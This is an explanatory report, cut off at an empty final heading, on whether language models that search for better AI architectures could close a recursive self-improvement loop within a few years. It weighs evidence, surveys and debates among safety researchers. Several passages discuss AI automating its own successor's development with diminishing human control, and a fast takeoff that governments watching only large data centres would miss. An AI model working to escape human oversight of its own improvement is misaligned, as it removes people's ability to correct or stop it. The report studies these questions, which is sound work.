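# Could language models that find better AI architectures close a self-improvement loop within a few years?

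## What an architecture is and what it would take to close the loop

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s. It has become a practical question because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the code at the companies that develop them and carry out parts of AI research. Some people expect such a model to find a better design for AI systems, the resulting system to find a better one still, and the cycle to sustain itself within a few years. That expectation rests on several separate claims. Seeing where they could fail requires knowing what the "design" of an AI system is and what else an AI could improve instead.

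### Networks, training and the transformer

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The network in a language model takes in text, turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. During training, a program compares the network's prediction with the word that really came next, calculates how a small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over trillions of words.

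All this calculation is called compute. Developers use it to train models, run the finished models and test new ideas. Because compute is expensive, much AI research is aimed at getting the same performance with less of it. A method's efficiency gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, so a method that needs half the compute has an efficiency gain of two.

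A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they are connected. People normally fix it before training starts. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that ordinary machine learning adjusts the weights within a fixed architecture. A training run can therefore change billions of weights without changing the architecture.

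The best-known change of architecture came in 2017. Until then, the leading translation systems mostly used recurrence, which meant that the network read text one word at a time and updated a running summary at each word. It couldn't process the five-hundredth word until it had processed the 499 before it, which made it slow, because the chips that run neural networks are fast only when they do thousands of multiplications at once. Information from an early word could also be lost over hundreds of updates. *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper mostly by Google researchers, dropped recurrence and named the resulting architecture the transformer.

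In a transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query, number by number, with the key of each word in the passage and adds up the products, which gives a high score where the two lists match. A further step turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, each counted according to its share. In "the dog chased the cat because it was hungry", a trained network can give "dog" a large share when it processes "it", however many words lie between them. In symbols the operation is

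$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole passage, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that produces the shares. No word waits for another, so during training a chip can work on the entire passage at once. On a test of English-to-German translation the smaller of the two transformers in the paper scored 27.3 on a standard quality scale, against 24.6 for Google's recurrent system, and by the researchers' own estimate it took about a seventh of the compute to train.

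Researchers were already adding attention to recurrent networks before 2017. The discovery that year was that a network could work without the recurrence. Current leading language models still use descendants of the resulting design, the transformer, though it may not be the best possible architecture. It compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. This is one of several things people are trying to improve.

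A paradigm is broader than an architecture because it also includes the training method and the source of learning. Today's models do nearly all their learning before release. With continual learning, a system would keep learning from its own experience after deployment and retain what it learned. Such a system could well count as a new paradigm even if it still used the transformer.

### Four things an AI can improve

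A language model can do research only as an agent, that is, when someone sets it up to act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results. The code, tools and instructions around the model that make this possible are its harness. An agent doing AI research can then work on four rather different things:

- the architecture, as when attention replaced recurrence;
- the training method and the data, such as which texts or exercises the network learns from and how the program adjusts the weights;
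- the low-level code that carries out the network's operations on chips, where a faster version gives the same answers in less time;
- the harness, which developers can rewrite without touching the model's weights at all.

Much of the published research on "self-improvement" leaves the architecture unchanged. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model, a harness and an environment, and defines an improvement to the model as a change to its weights. Ren and colleagues similarly divide the field into weight updates, which are slower and more stable, and harness updates, which are faster and easier to undo. Neither scheme has a separate category for new architectures.

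Success with one target is fairly weak evidence of success with the others, mainly because the tests differ so much. A programmer can check in minutes whether new chip code produces the same output in less time. Testing a new harness takes somewhat longer, since someone has to rerun a set of tasks with it. Testing a new architecture usually means training a new network from scratch, because weights that fit one set of operations are of little use in another. Training at full size is so expensive that researchers first run proxy experiments, in which they test a design on small models and guess how it would perform in a large one. An agent that excels when feedback is quick and exact may do much worse when it is slow and inconclusive.

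The targets affect one another. Faster chip code frees compute for experiments on architectures, and a better harness may make the agent that runs them more useful. Some systems work on several targets together. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, varies model designs, training methods and data in one loop, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. Any gain from such a system has to be traced to the changes that produced it.

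### Good's argument and what it left out

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of this idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," a line that Ren and colleagues use as their epigraph.

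Good's argument is short because he defines the machine as better than everyone at everything, which includes AI research. The only open question is whether anyone can build it. The current version of the argument starts with language models that are costly and often clumsy as researchers, so it has to justify steps that followed directly from Good's definition. Good also didn't describe a mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) corrects the popular picture of a single program rewriting itself. The process could also run through a system of agents, people, automatic tests and data centres, provided the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

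In two early designs for self-improving programs, the difficulty was determining which changes were improvements. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would help, but such proofs are hardly ever available in real research. Language models have made it far easier to propose sensible changes, but someone or something still has to determine which ones are improvements.

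### Assistance, a single improvement and compounding

An AI can assist a human researcher by writing code, or it can make an improvement on its own by proposing a change, testing it and correctly deciding to keep it. Its improvements compound only if they make the next round of improvement more productive. Many successes at assisting researchers or making improvements alone do not show that this is happening.

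Liu and colleagues write one round of the process as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\,\Phi^{(k)}\right).$$

Here X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback on it, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes and selects changes. If X gets better over many rounds while I stays the same, the process is ordinary optimisation, which is often very useful. The process becomes recursive when I also gets better.

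Most published work shows improvement in the product rather than in the system that improves it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies in full, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Nine in ten of these tested the final product in some way beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 22 percent ran the whole loop more than once and checked the results. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver. Only four of them ran the clean test of that claim, which is to give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Passing tests along the way doesn't guarantee progress either. In one robotics study they cite, successive changes passed their tests, but the robot never managed the target task. These figures cover only public papers,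 and the leading companies may have better evidence internally, but the published evidence is a thin basis for saying that recursion has been observed. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly concluded that systems keep useful changes and in limited settings improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet established reliable acceleration.

A separate matter is how much of the work people have handed over. In September 2026 thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a scale for this in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the five levels:

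- At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
- At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and chooses how to fix them.
- At Levels 3 and 4, it also chooses what the model should learn next and how the model should keep adapting once people are using it.
- At Level 5, it can rework the very procedure that produces the improvements.

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale. Of these, 75.4 percent fell at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. A Level 5 rating does not mean that a paper shows runaway improvement, because the levels describe who controls decisions, not whether the decisions are good. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release.

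From here on, this report uses "closed loop" in a stricter sense, to mean recursive self-improvement that continues from one generation to the next without people supplying ideas or choosing which results to keep. Reports from inside AI development indicate that current practice falls short of that. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, uses a different five-level scale, on which the top level requires AI to identify research objectives for itself. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of development task for how much responsibility agents could assume. One of the 99 ratings was at the top level, and the team placed no task there overall. Nine people's judgments of their own field are weak evidence, but they agree with Der Spiegel's reporting from summer 2026. It found that people still chose which part of the code AI should improve, and that Anthropic's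 developers, who used AI to write more than 80 percent of their code, still had to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet".

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a loop that starts with architectures and closes soon can now be set out in full.

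1. Today's language models, or ones much like them, can find an architecture better than the current transformer.
2. The find holds at full scale.
3. The system built on it is a better AI researcher than the system that found it.
4. The next find therefore comes sooner than the last.
5. All this happens within a few years.

None of these premises follows from the one before. Experiments in which language models search for architectures bear directly on the first premise, but they nearly always use small networks. A trick that helps a small network may supply something a large one learns anyway, and the gain then shrinks or disappears as the network grows.

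The third premise is easy to overlook. Suppose a new architecture has an efficiency gain of two. For the same money, its developers can train a model as if they had twice the compute, which will probably make it more capable in general. It may or may not also have better research taste, meaning skill at choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. If the new system only predicts text more cheaply, it helps the next round of research about as much as a cut in chip prices would. That would be some help, and possibly a lot if compute is what limits research.

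Even if the loop closes, progress may not keep accelerating. In November 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a passage, apparently Anthropic's, about efficiency gains, which it calls "compute multipliers". According to the passage, these gains build on each other, and Claude will come to discover them "entirely by itself", so that their number grows faster and faster. Gains do multiply, so two twofold gains make a fourfold gain. But the claim that Claude will find them by itself at an increasing rate is a forecast, apparently from a company with an interest in its being believed. If the first doubling takes a year and the second takes fifteen months because the easy improvements have already been found, the gains still multiply but progress slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough calculation from existing data and concludes that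 the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

The deadline is a separate, fifth premise, since the first four could all come true over thirty years. The argument needs all five. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together a chance of about 33 percent (0.8^5). The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, but it shows how someone can find every premise likely and still bet against the conclusion.

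The main counterargument is that the next architecture or paradigm needs a new insight that today's models may be unable to produce, however many experiments they run. Nobody can forecast when such an insight will come, so nobody has good grounds for saying that the loop will close within a few years.

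## The case that today's models are good enough to start the loop

Many people who expect today's models to start the loop agree that these models are poor at coming up with original ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, as far as he could tell. He still put the chance of a leading model training its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent, because he thought AI might not need such ideas to automate its own development.

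Proponents argue that today's models could start the loop without thinking like great scientists. A language model can try far more designs than a human team can, and a program can score each one, so the search can work even if very few designs succeed. Most AI research is routine work, and models already do much of it well. If the search finds a better architecture, companies can use it immediately because the data centres are already running.

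### Many cheap trials, one success

Suppose that each design a model proposes has a probability p of being a real improvement. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one design in a thousand is good, a hundred trials give about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one, and three thousand give a 95 percent chance. A human researcher could not sustain a career with a success rate that low, but a program can run the three thousand trials.

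The search also has to be worth its cost. If one trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. At $2,000 a trial and one success in a thousand, that comes to $2 million. A developer spending a billion dollars on training would earn that back with a saving of 0.2 percent, and could use the improvement in every later training run. These figures are only illustrative, but agent labour is cheap. In one safety project at Anthropic, agents did 800 hours of research on about $18,000 of compute.

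In an example Clark gives, mathematicians tried a Gemini model on around 700 of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. Even a success rate of about 2 percent was enough to produce new results, because the failures did no harm beyond the time people spent checking them. Models have since become much better at mathematics.

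In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI applied the same method to AI research. Working with Oxford and Cambridge, it had a language model write candidate training methods in an evolutionary loop, where each generation builds on the better candidates from the last. The loop produced DiscoPOP, a method for training a model to give answers people prefer. Sakana compares this kind of search to biological evolution, which is probably the best precedent for the argument because it produced human intelligence without any understanding to guide it. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it doesn't show that a few thousand trials would be enough.

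In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests score them. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that it sped up part of Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, and that it also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. At Google's scale, even small savings like these would make up for a great many failed attempts. However, the speed-up came from better low-level code, and Clark himself warns that such code is unusually well suited to AI research because it is easy to check.

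Architectures are harder to test, but one company is trying to avoid training a new network for each one. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works on networks while they train, including nanochat, a small open-source language model. The agent reads the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the architecture. If this works generally, one training run could test many ideas. The results could also mislead, because a change that helps a half-trained network may not be the best choice when training from the start.

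### Most progress is incremental

Clark thinks most AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Occasionally someone has an idea such as the transformer or the mixture of experts (a design in which only part of the network processes each word). The rest of the time, researchers enlarge part of a working system, fix what breaks and repeat. They also often run known experiments with different settings. Good intuition helps people pick the settings, but a program can pick them too. Clark's early example is neural architecture search, in which programs tried out network designs.

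He and Marina Favaro make the same argument in *When AI builds itself*, written for the Anthropic Institute, so the two texts shouldn't count as independent support. In the essay, they argue that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that progress in between depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run at once, how fast they run and how soon the results come back. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

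Favaro and Clark also claim that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. In their account, people would set directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. I don't think continued compounding follows from this. If direction-setting is 5 percent of the work and people can't do it any faster, the whole process can become at most twenty times faster, however good Claude gets at the other 95 percent. That would be an extraordinary speed-up, but to exceed it, Claude would have to take over some of the direction-setting, which requires research taste.

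This argument also doesn't fit a loop that starts with a new architecture. If most progress comes from small fixes, models could improve AI for years without replacing the transformer. That would be a kind of recursive self-improvement, but it would give no reason to expect a new architecture soon. Big ideas of that kind arrive years apart, which is, if anything, a reason to expect a wait. A supporter can reply that big ideas come out of large numbers of small experiments, so running ten times as many should bring the next one sooner. That may be right, but it is an extra assumption that success at routine work doesn't establish.

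In their essay, Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could give a model the judgment to choose which problems matter. In one of the three futures they describe, adding compute and data never produces that judgment, and progress stalls until someone has a new idea, such as an architecture that replaces the transformer. They consider this unlikely because every capability they can measure, including soft ones such as code quality, has kept improving so far.

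That is a reasonable basis for optimism about what they measure. But their most direct test of research judgment is about choosing the next step in a session that a person has already started, which is a much narrower decision than what to work on for the next year. If the concession is correct, the case depends almost entirely on using many cheap trials, because a model without good judgment would have to find the architecture that makes good judgment possible.

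### The data centres already exist

A better architecture found twenty years ago would have been of limited use until computers became more powerful, but one found now could run on data centres that companies built for transformers. People who write about AI risk call this an overhang, meaning hardware already in place that better software could use at once. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025*, a LessWrong post by RussellThor, argues that someone who knew the formula for intelligence in 2005 could safely have published it, because the computers of the time were too weak for it to be dangerous.

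The overhang speeds up the loop by shortening the time between finding a design and having a better researcher. Developers would still need to train a large model, but they wouldn't need to build anything first.

This assumes that the new architecture suits existing chips. In July 2026 RussellThor pointed out that transformers succeeded partly because their calculations fit the hardware so well, and that a training method closer to the brain's probably would not fit it as well. An automated search could deal with this by scoring each design on the chips companies already own. It would then tend to find designs that developers can use immediately, but would pass over any that need different hardware, however good they are.

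### A doubter who gives the search even odds

In January 2025, RussellThor put the chance at 75 percent that transformers, the current architecture, could not scale to a system that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. RussellThor still expects transformers to be useful in the search for a replacement, where they might help people by suggesting experiments and studying how brains work.

In July 2026 RussellThor still thought transformers would fall short of transformative AI, mainly because they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. But RussellThor now gave a 50 percent chance that transformers would find a better architecture by 2030.

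Someone can hold both views because searching for architectures takes much less than general intelligence. The model has to write working code, vary designs sensibly, run the tests and keep track of the results. It can do this even if it is slow to learn new skills, unreliable outside programming and dull in conversation. RussellThor had just found an OpenAI model rather dull. Given the surprising fact that no mirror, however large, can focus sunlight to heat a spot above the temperature of the sun's surface, the model was asked for similar facts and failed repeatedly.

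The 50 percent estimate is one person's judgment with no calculation behind it, so it is weak evidence about what will happen. It is also a little ambiguous, because the post moves between transformers finding the architecture and transformers greatly speeding up the search for it, and a model that speeds up a human search has not closed the loop.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar bet from a more optimistic starting point in a talk to students in February 2026. He bet that there was another architecture to find, as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, and he suggested using AI to help look for it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that bigger transformers won't lead to artificial general intelligence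 (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual work in general. Altman doesn't seem to have meant that, because The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students in the same talk that they would graduate into a world with AGI.

His colleague Greg Brockman is even more confident in the current design. In an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that text models would reach AGI. If he is right, a loop could start without any new architecture. RussellThor's version is easier to defend than either executive's because it stays plausible even if transformers never become generally intelligent.

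### Scoring, luck and competence

The case depends most on the premise that proposed architectures can be scored automatically. If the scoring test takes little compute and is always right, almost any searcher that makes some good proposals will eventually succeed, because it doesn't have to judge them itself. If the test is often wrong, more trials produce more false winners.

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 designs, of which 10 are real improvements. A test passes all 10, but also 5 percent of the others, or about 500. Only about one in fifty of the designs that pass is then a real improvement. A second test with the same error rate would cut the false positives to about 25, and a third would leave one or two, so repeated testing can remove nearly all of them if the tests' errors are independent.

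In AI research, repeated experiments often share the same mistakes. A bug in the training code can make the same bad design look good every time, and so can a weak baseline, meaning a poorly tuned version of the old design used for comparison. The researcher Leo Gao, in *leogao's shortform*, warns that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work and that most look good only against a weak baseline. He estimates that a surprising result in your own experiment is 80 percent likely to be a bug. These are rules of thumb from experience, not measurements, but Wen similarly lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on self-improving systems.

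Gao also notes that a good idea can take many tries before it works. This may be the more serious problem for a clumsy searcher, which has few good ideas. If it implements one badly, that version will rightly fail the test, and the search will move on.

A weakness of the formula for many trials is that it treats them as independent. A model that learned from published research may keep proposing variations on published ideas. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the designs it would propose include one that works, no number of trials can raise its chance of success above 50 percent.

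If a model finds a better architecture after 10,000 trials, it may have been lucky, meaning that random changes to existing designs would have done as well on the same budget. Or it may have searched competently, by learning from failures and choosing candidates that were much more likely than average to work. The successful design would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to run random variation, the model and a stronger model on the same budget, then count how many of the designs each one finds hold up in independent testing.

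Whether a model found a better architecture through competence or luck hardly matters for a single discovery, but it matters for a loop. A competent searcher that becomes more capable can choose better candidates, so its success rate may rise from one generation to the next. A lucky searcher gains mainly from cheaper trials. If the new architecture is twice as efficient, the same money buys perhaps twice as many trials. The next discovery then comes sooner only if using up the easiest find has cut the chance of success per trial by less than half.

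## The case that a new insight must come first

Running thousands of trials helps only if the right design is sometimes among the proposals. Some researchers doubt that it would be, because they think the next large step in AI depends on one or more ideas that nobody has had yet and that language models are poorly suited to finding. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) presents the most detailed version of this view. It is also the most alarming version, because in his account the new idea would make a self-improvement loop unnecessary.

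### One undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, believes that language models will never be able to conceive and carry out large projects alone. His example is writing a business plan, founding the company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Since people can do this, there must be some algorithm that can. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers are compensating with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

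His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million units with much the same layered structure, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. The plan for the brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with that same brain went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them does anything impressive.

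This is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that it is simple or would be quick to develop. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, replied under the post that the brain looks far more complex to him than a language model. He added that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Someone could explain the core of today's language models in thirty pages, but the models still took many years of research.

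In 2025 Byrnes argued that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody had found it, despite the money on offer. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Some proofs look elegant in hindsight but were very hard to find. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. The example still shows that a problem can defeat people for more than 160 years, but it no longer suggests that such problems have to wait for people to solve them.

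*Foom & Doom 1* offers little argument that language models couldn't find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help with the search in the way that Google and PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, already do. He says he isn't sure he cares if he is wrong about that, because he is worried about what happens after the discovery. The comparison with ordinary software is less convincing now that models write most of the code at Anthropic. His followers on X already rated language models a bigger help to programmers than code editors in a 2025 poll. But a model can be an excellent programmer and still not come up with the new algorithm, and Byrnes didn't argue that point properly until later.

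### Thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in essentially every field. He estimates that this would take at most about two years, in which fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work. By comparison, he says the same transition takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research.

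The estimate leaves out the work of making the new approach relevant, which could take decades. The estimate rests on a difference in how the two kinds of system learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. Byrnes expects the new kind to resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It would have to work everything out from scratch, so it would do nothing that language models can't already do until researchers had removed nearly all the obstacles. After that, developers could make it larger, speed it up and copy it.

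He also expects it to need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. He suggests that training it would take at least a thousand times fewer calculations than training GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would do 2 × 10²² in roughly three weeks, which is roughly consistent with his guess that a training run would last a couple of weeks. But his estimates come from his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the post.

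If he is right, people would get hardly any warning, because the system would look like an obscure research toy until shortly before it became dangerous. Its developers might never release a weaker version. Tens of thousands of people would have enough hardware to train it, so governments that watched only the largest data centres would miss most of them.

Nor would the danger depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

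$$\text{rate of improvement}=\frac{\text{effort applied}}{\text{difficulty of improving}}.$$

People who expect language models to take off think improvement will get harder, but AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once someone has the right algorithm, so a small human team could make the remaining progress with ordinary effort. Self-improving AI would make an already short period shorter. He therefore rejects the idea that today's models will start a self-improvement loop, and is more frightened than most people who expect one.

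### Greenblatt's reasons to expect a slower change

Greenblatt thinks an inefficient version would come first. Early developers might need a thousand times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime to build a system that matches top experts, and they could get it from the large data centres built for language models. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

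Byrnes couldn't think of anything that would let a system at that stage do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests the time it takes to make an algorithm a thousand times more efficient. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they will find the remaining tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. In a note added in July 2026, he also argued that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent they are real, comes from the models' dependence on data and compute and would not recur in a brain-like system.

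Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new approach with language models, or at least to train it partly on human writing. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes answered that imitation might get in the way of learning. Someone who hears a sentence she doesn't understand tries to work out what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would not help her learn. But developers don't have to reproduce human learning exactly. They would only need to find some use for human data, and they would have strong commercial reasons to look for one.

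Their third disagreement is about how fast a system passes through the range of human ability. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero was hard to get to the level of a skilled player and then easy to make superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute moved it up by two to four standard deviations, measured on the spread of ability among human Go players. By his reckoning a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so the climb would take around 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where systems match the best people. If that rate held over the same distance of 5.5, the climb would take

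$$10^{5.5/1.2}\approx 38{,}000$$

times the compute. A developer starting from one graphics card could perhaps find that much, but one already using a large data centre could not. How abrupt the change would be therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first working version is, and nobody knows that.

Greenblatt's replies don't show that language models will find the new algorithm. But they make a self-improvement loop more relevant after the discovery, because a system that spends a year or more at roughly human level has time to do research on its successor.

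### Why an imitator might never become a learner

Most of today's models lack continual learning. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a model that discusses a topic in one conversation usually doesn't remember it in the next. Developers try to make up for this by storing notes and letting models read much longer texts. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that these measures help a model keep track of information but don't give it new ways of thinking. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she could become after twenty years in a field.

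Byrnes doubts that a model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating people who are learning. His thought experiment uses the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the program's moves in the game Breakout as the program goes from random play to skill over a million steps. The experimenters then fix the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes expects it never to get much better than the play it was trained on.

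The original program improved by repeatedly changing its weights. The transformer can't change its own weights, so it would have to calculate what millions of changes to a different network would have done. An imitator with unlimited compute could do this, but Byrnes thinks that in practice the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out.

Commenters objected that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it back later. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then give the finished model linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them, because the concepts depend on one another and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it produces each word. Its weights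 also stay the same from one word to the next. He thinks the model's own notes wouldn't help, because it wouldn't understand them any better than the textbooks.

A commenter answered that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, could train a model to write notes suited to its own use. If the notes explained a concept well enough, the commenter argued, the model would grasp it quickly the next time and build on it. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, so both positions rest on judgments about what a transformer can do in principle and what it would learn in practice.

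The same commenter's more important objection for a self-improvement loop is that automating AI research may not require learning this deep. Statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and many easy improvements remain that need little new understanding. If that is right, a model could do a great deal of AI research without being able to learn linear algebra from a book.

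Developers can also change the weights between models. A model could solve problems using long notes, and its successor could train on the solutions. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026. In it, a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He believes that no closed system of language models can invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, which comes close to saying that a closed loop of language models is impossible. When someone cited a new mathematics system as a possible counterexample, he replied that it relied on a program that checks proofs, which human mathematicians did without for most of history, and added that time will tell.

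Even if Byrnes is right about all of this, a system that lacks an ability can still find a design that has it, as evolution did with the brain. He expects continual learning to arrive as ordinary code, and language models are very good at writing code. His argument is about what a model can become by imitation, so he would need a further argument to show that there are limits on what it can discover.

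A footnote in his post suggests what that step could be. Searching automatically over learning algorithms takes so much computation that even ambitious attempts explore only about 100 bits of choices, equivalent to 100 yes-or-no decisions. Specifying the full code of a learning algorithm takes far more. Yet even 100 decisions allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try at random. A language model therefore has to narrow the search to promising designs. If the right design is unlike any published one, the model has to generate new ideas to find it.

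### Copied ideas and original ones

Two other AI safety researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, debated whether models have such ideas in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gave about a 50 percent chance of general AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. He admitted that his estimate moved between years and decades depending on whom he had been talking to.

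Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them by trying an enormous variety of designs and testing how well each developed into a working mind over a lifetime of experience. People have found few of these ideas so far. He doesn't think the performance of current systems shows that people are close to finding the rest, since these systems do badly at truly novel tasks and need much more data than people do.

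He calls an idea "originary" if the person who has it worked it out instead of copying it, even if someone else had it first. A child forms the concept of a chair largely alone and then attaches the word to it, whereas he thinks language models get their concepts from people. He accepts that models perform more tasks every year, but asks why anyone should infer from this that current research will soon make them good at novel tasks.

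Demski began by rating GPT-1's writing in 2018 at about elementary-school level and Claude 3 Opus's in 2024 at graduate-school level. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that it wouldn't be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

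Demski next argued that companies change their methods when the old ones stop producing gains. Imitation alone limits a model to roughly what people can write. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. With o1 in 2024, it introduced reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Demski asked what the next four years might bring after two such changes in the last four. That record is a fair reason to expect further progress, but human researchers made both changes, so it isn't evidence that models will make the next one.

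The loop fits better with Benson-Tilsen's idea of a "deductive closure", which is everything that follows from combining what people already know. A model that could work through much of it would be formidable without having a single original idea in his sense. The transformer itself came largely from recombination, since it kept attention and dropped recurrence. If the next architecture comes about the same way, a model might well find it, but it couldn't deduce an algorithm that depends on undiscovered facts about the cortex.

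Demski thought models in 2025 were still far from this. They explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without mistakes he could find, but got basic things wrong when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He suspected that their training rewarded attempting an answer over admitting doubt, which developers could fix. He also thought the need for huge amounts of data might be temporary. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Transformer-based models in the challenge reached the level of GPT-2 after researchers changed the architecture and trained on the same data repeatedly.

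Someone at a live version of the debate compared this to whack-a-mole, because for every weakness Demski could explain away, another would appear. Demski replied that AI developers can keep dealing with new weaknesses because they can try again after each failure. They also don't have to remove every weakness themselves if models become good enough at the skills AI research needs to take over the work. Retries make eventual success more likely, but they take money and time, so only a limited number can fit within a few years.

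### A loop without general intelligence

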